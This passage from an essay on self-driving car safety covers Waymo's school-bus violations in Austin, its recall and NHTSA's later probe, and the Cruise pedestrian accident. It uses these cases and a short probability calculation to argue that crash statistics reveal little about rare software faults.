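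Other incidents also continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the US road safety regulator NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the school district had documented by late November. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had completed the update. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

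### Crash statistics as an alternative to proof

One could read these cases as an argument against relying on proofs at all. Few engineers would have included a pedestrian thrown from another car, a raised leg and a mistaken remote assistant in a plant model. Crash statistics include crashes with such causes even if nobody anticipated them. On this view, a fleet is safe enough if it causes much less harm per mile than human drivers do on comparable roads.

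Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the rate for human drivers. Like Waymo's figures for serious-injury crashes, this measures harm on real roads, which may matter more than any proof to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis.

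Statistics are much less informative about rare faults. The accident in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Cruise later estimated that its collision software could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. If such events are independent and happen once every M miles on average, the probability of seeing none in N miles is

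e^(−N/M).

For N = 5 million, this probability is 61 per cent if M is 10 million and 95 per cent if M is 100 million. Even with the fault in every car, the fleet was therefore likely to drive five million miles without such an event. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such events happen less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one.

Software updates make this harder, because miles driven before an update count as direct evidence about the new software only if the relevant behaviour stays the same. Waymo's August release introduced a fault into cars with an excellent record. The fault could not have shown up in miles driven before the release, and it did not show up in the crash statistics afterwards because no collisions occurred.

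A good overall safety record can also make a known defect seem acceptable. The day after the San Francisco accident, Cruise's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet on the road, citing that record. Cruise paused driverless operations on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. At the rate Cruise estimated, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average between one and ten such collisions annually.

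Comparing the cars with human drivers has a similar limit. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo car did no worse than most of the traffic around it. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a software fault can recur in 3,000 other cars.

Counting events works better when they are frequent and someone records them. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded violations that caused no crash, and in October 2025 Waymo's engineers found the August fault while analysing a rise in such events. Even so, the cars continued to share the road with school buses for about two months, from the broad release of the faulty software in mid-September until the update was complete.
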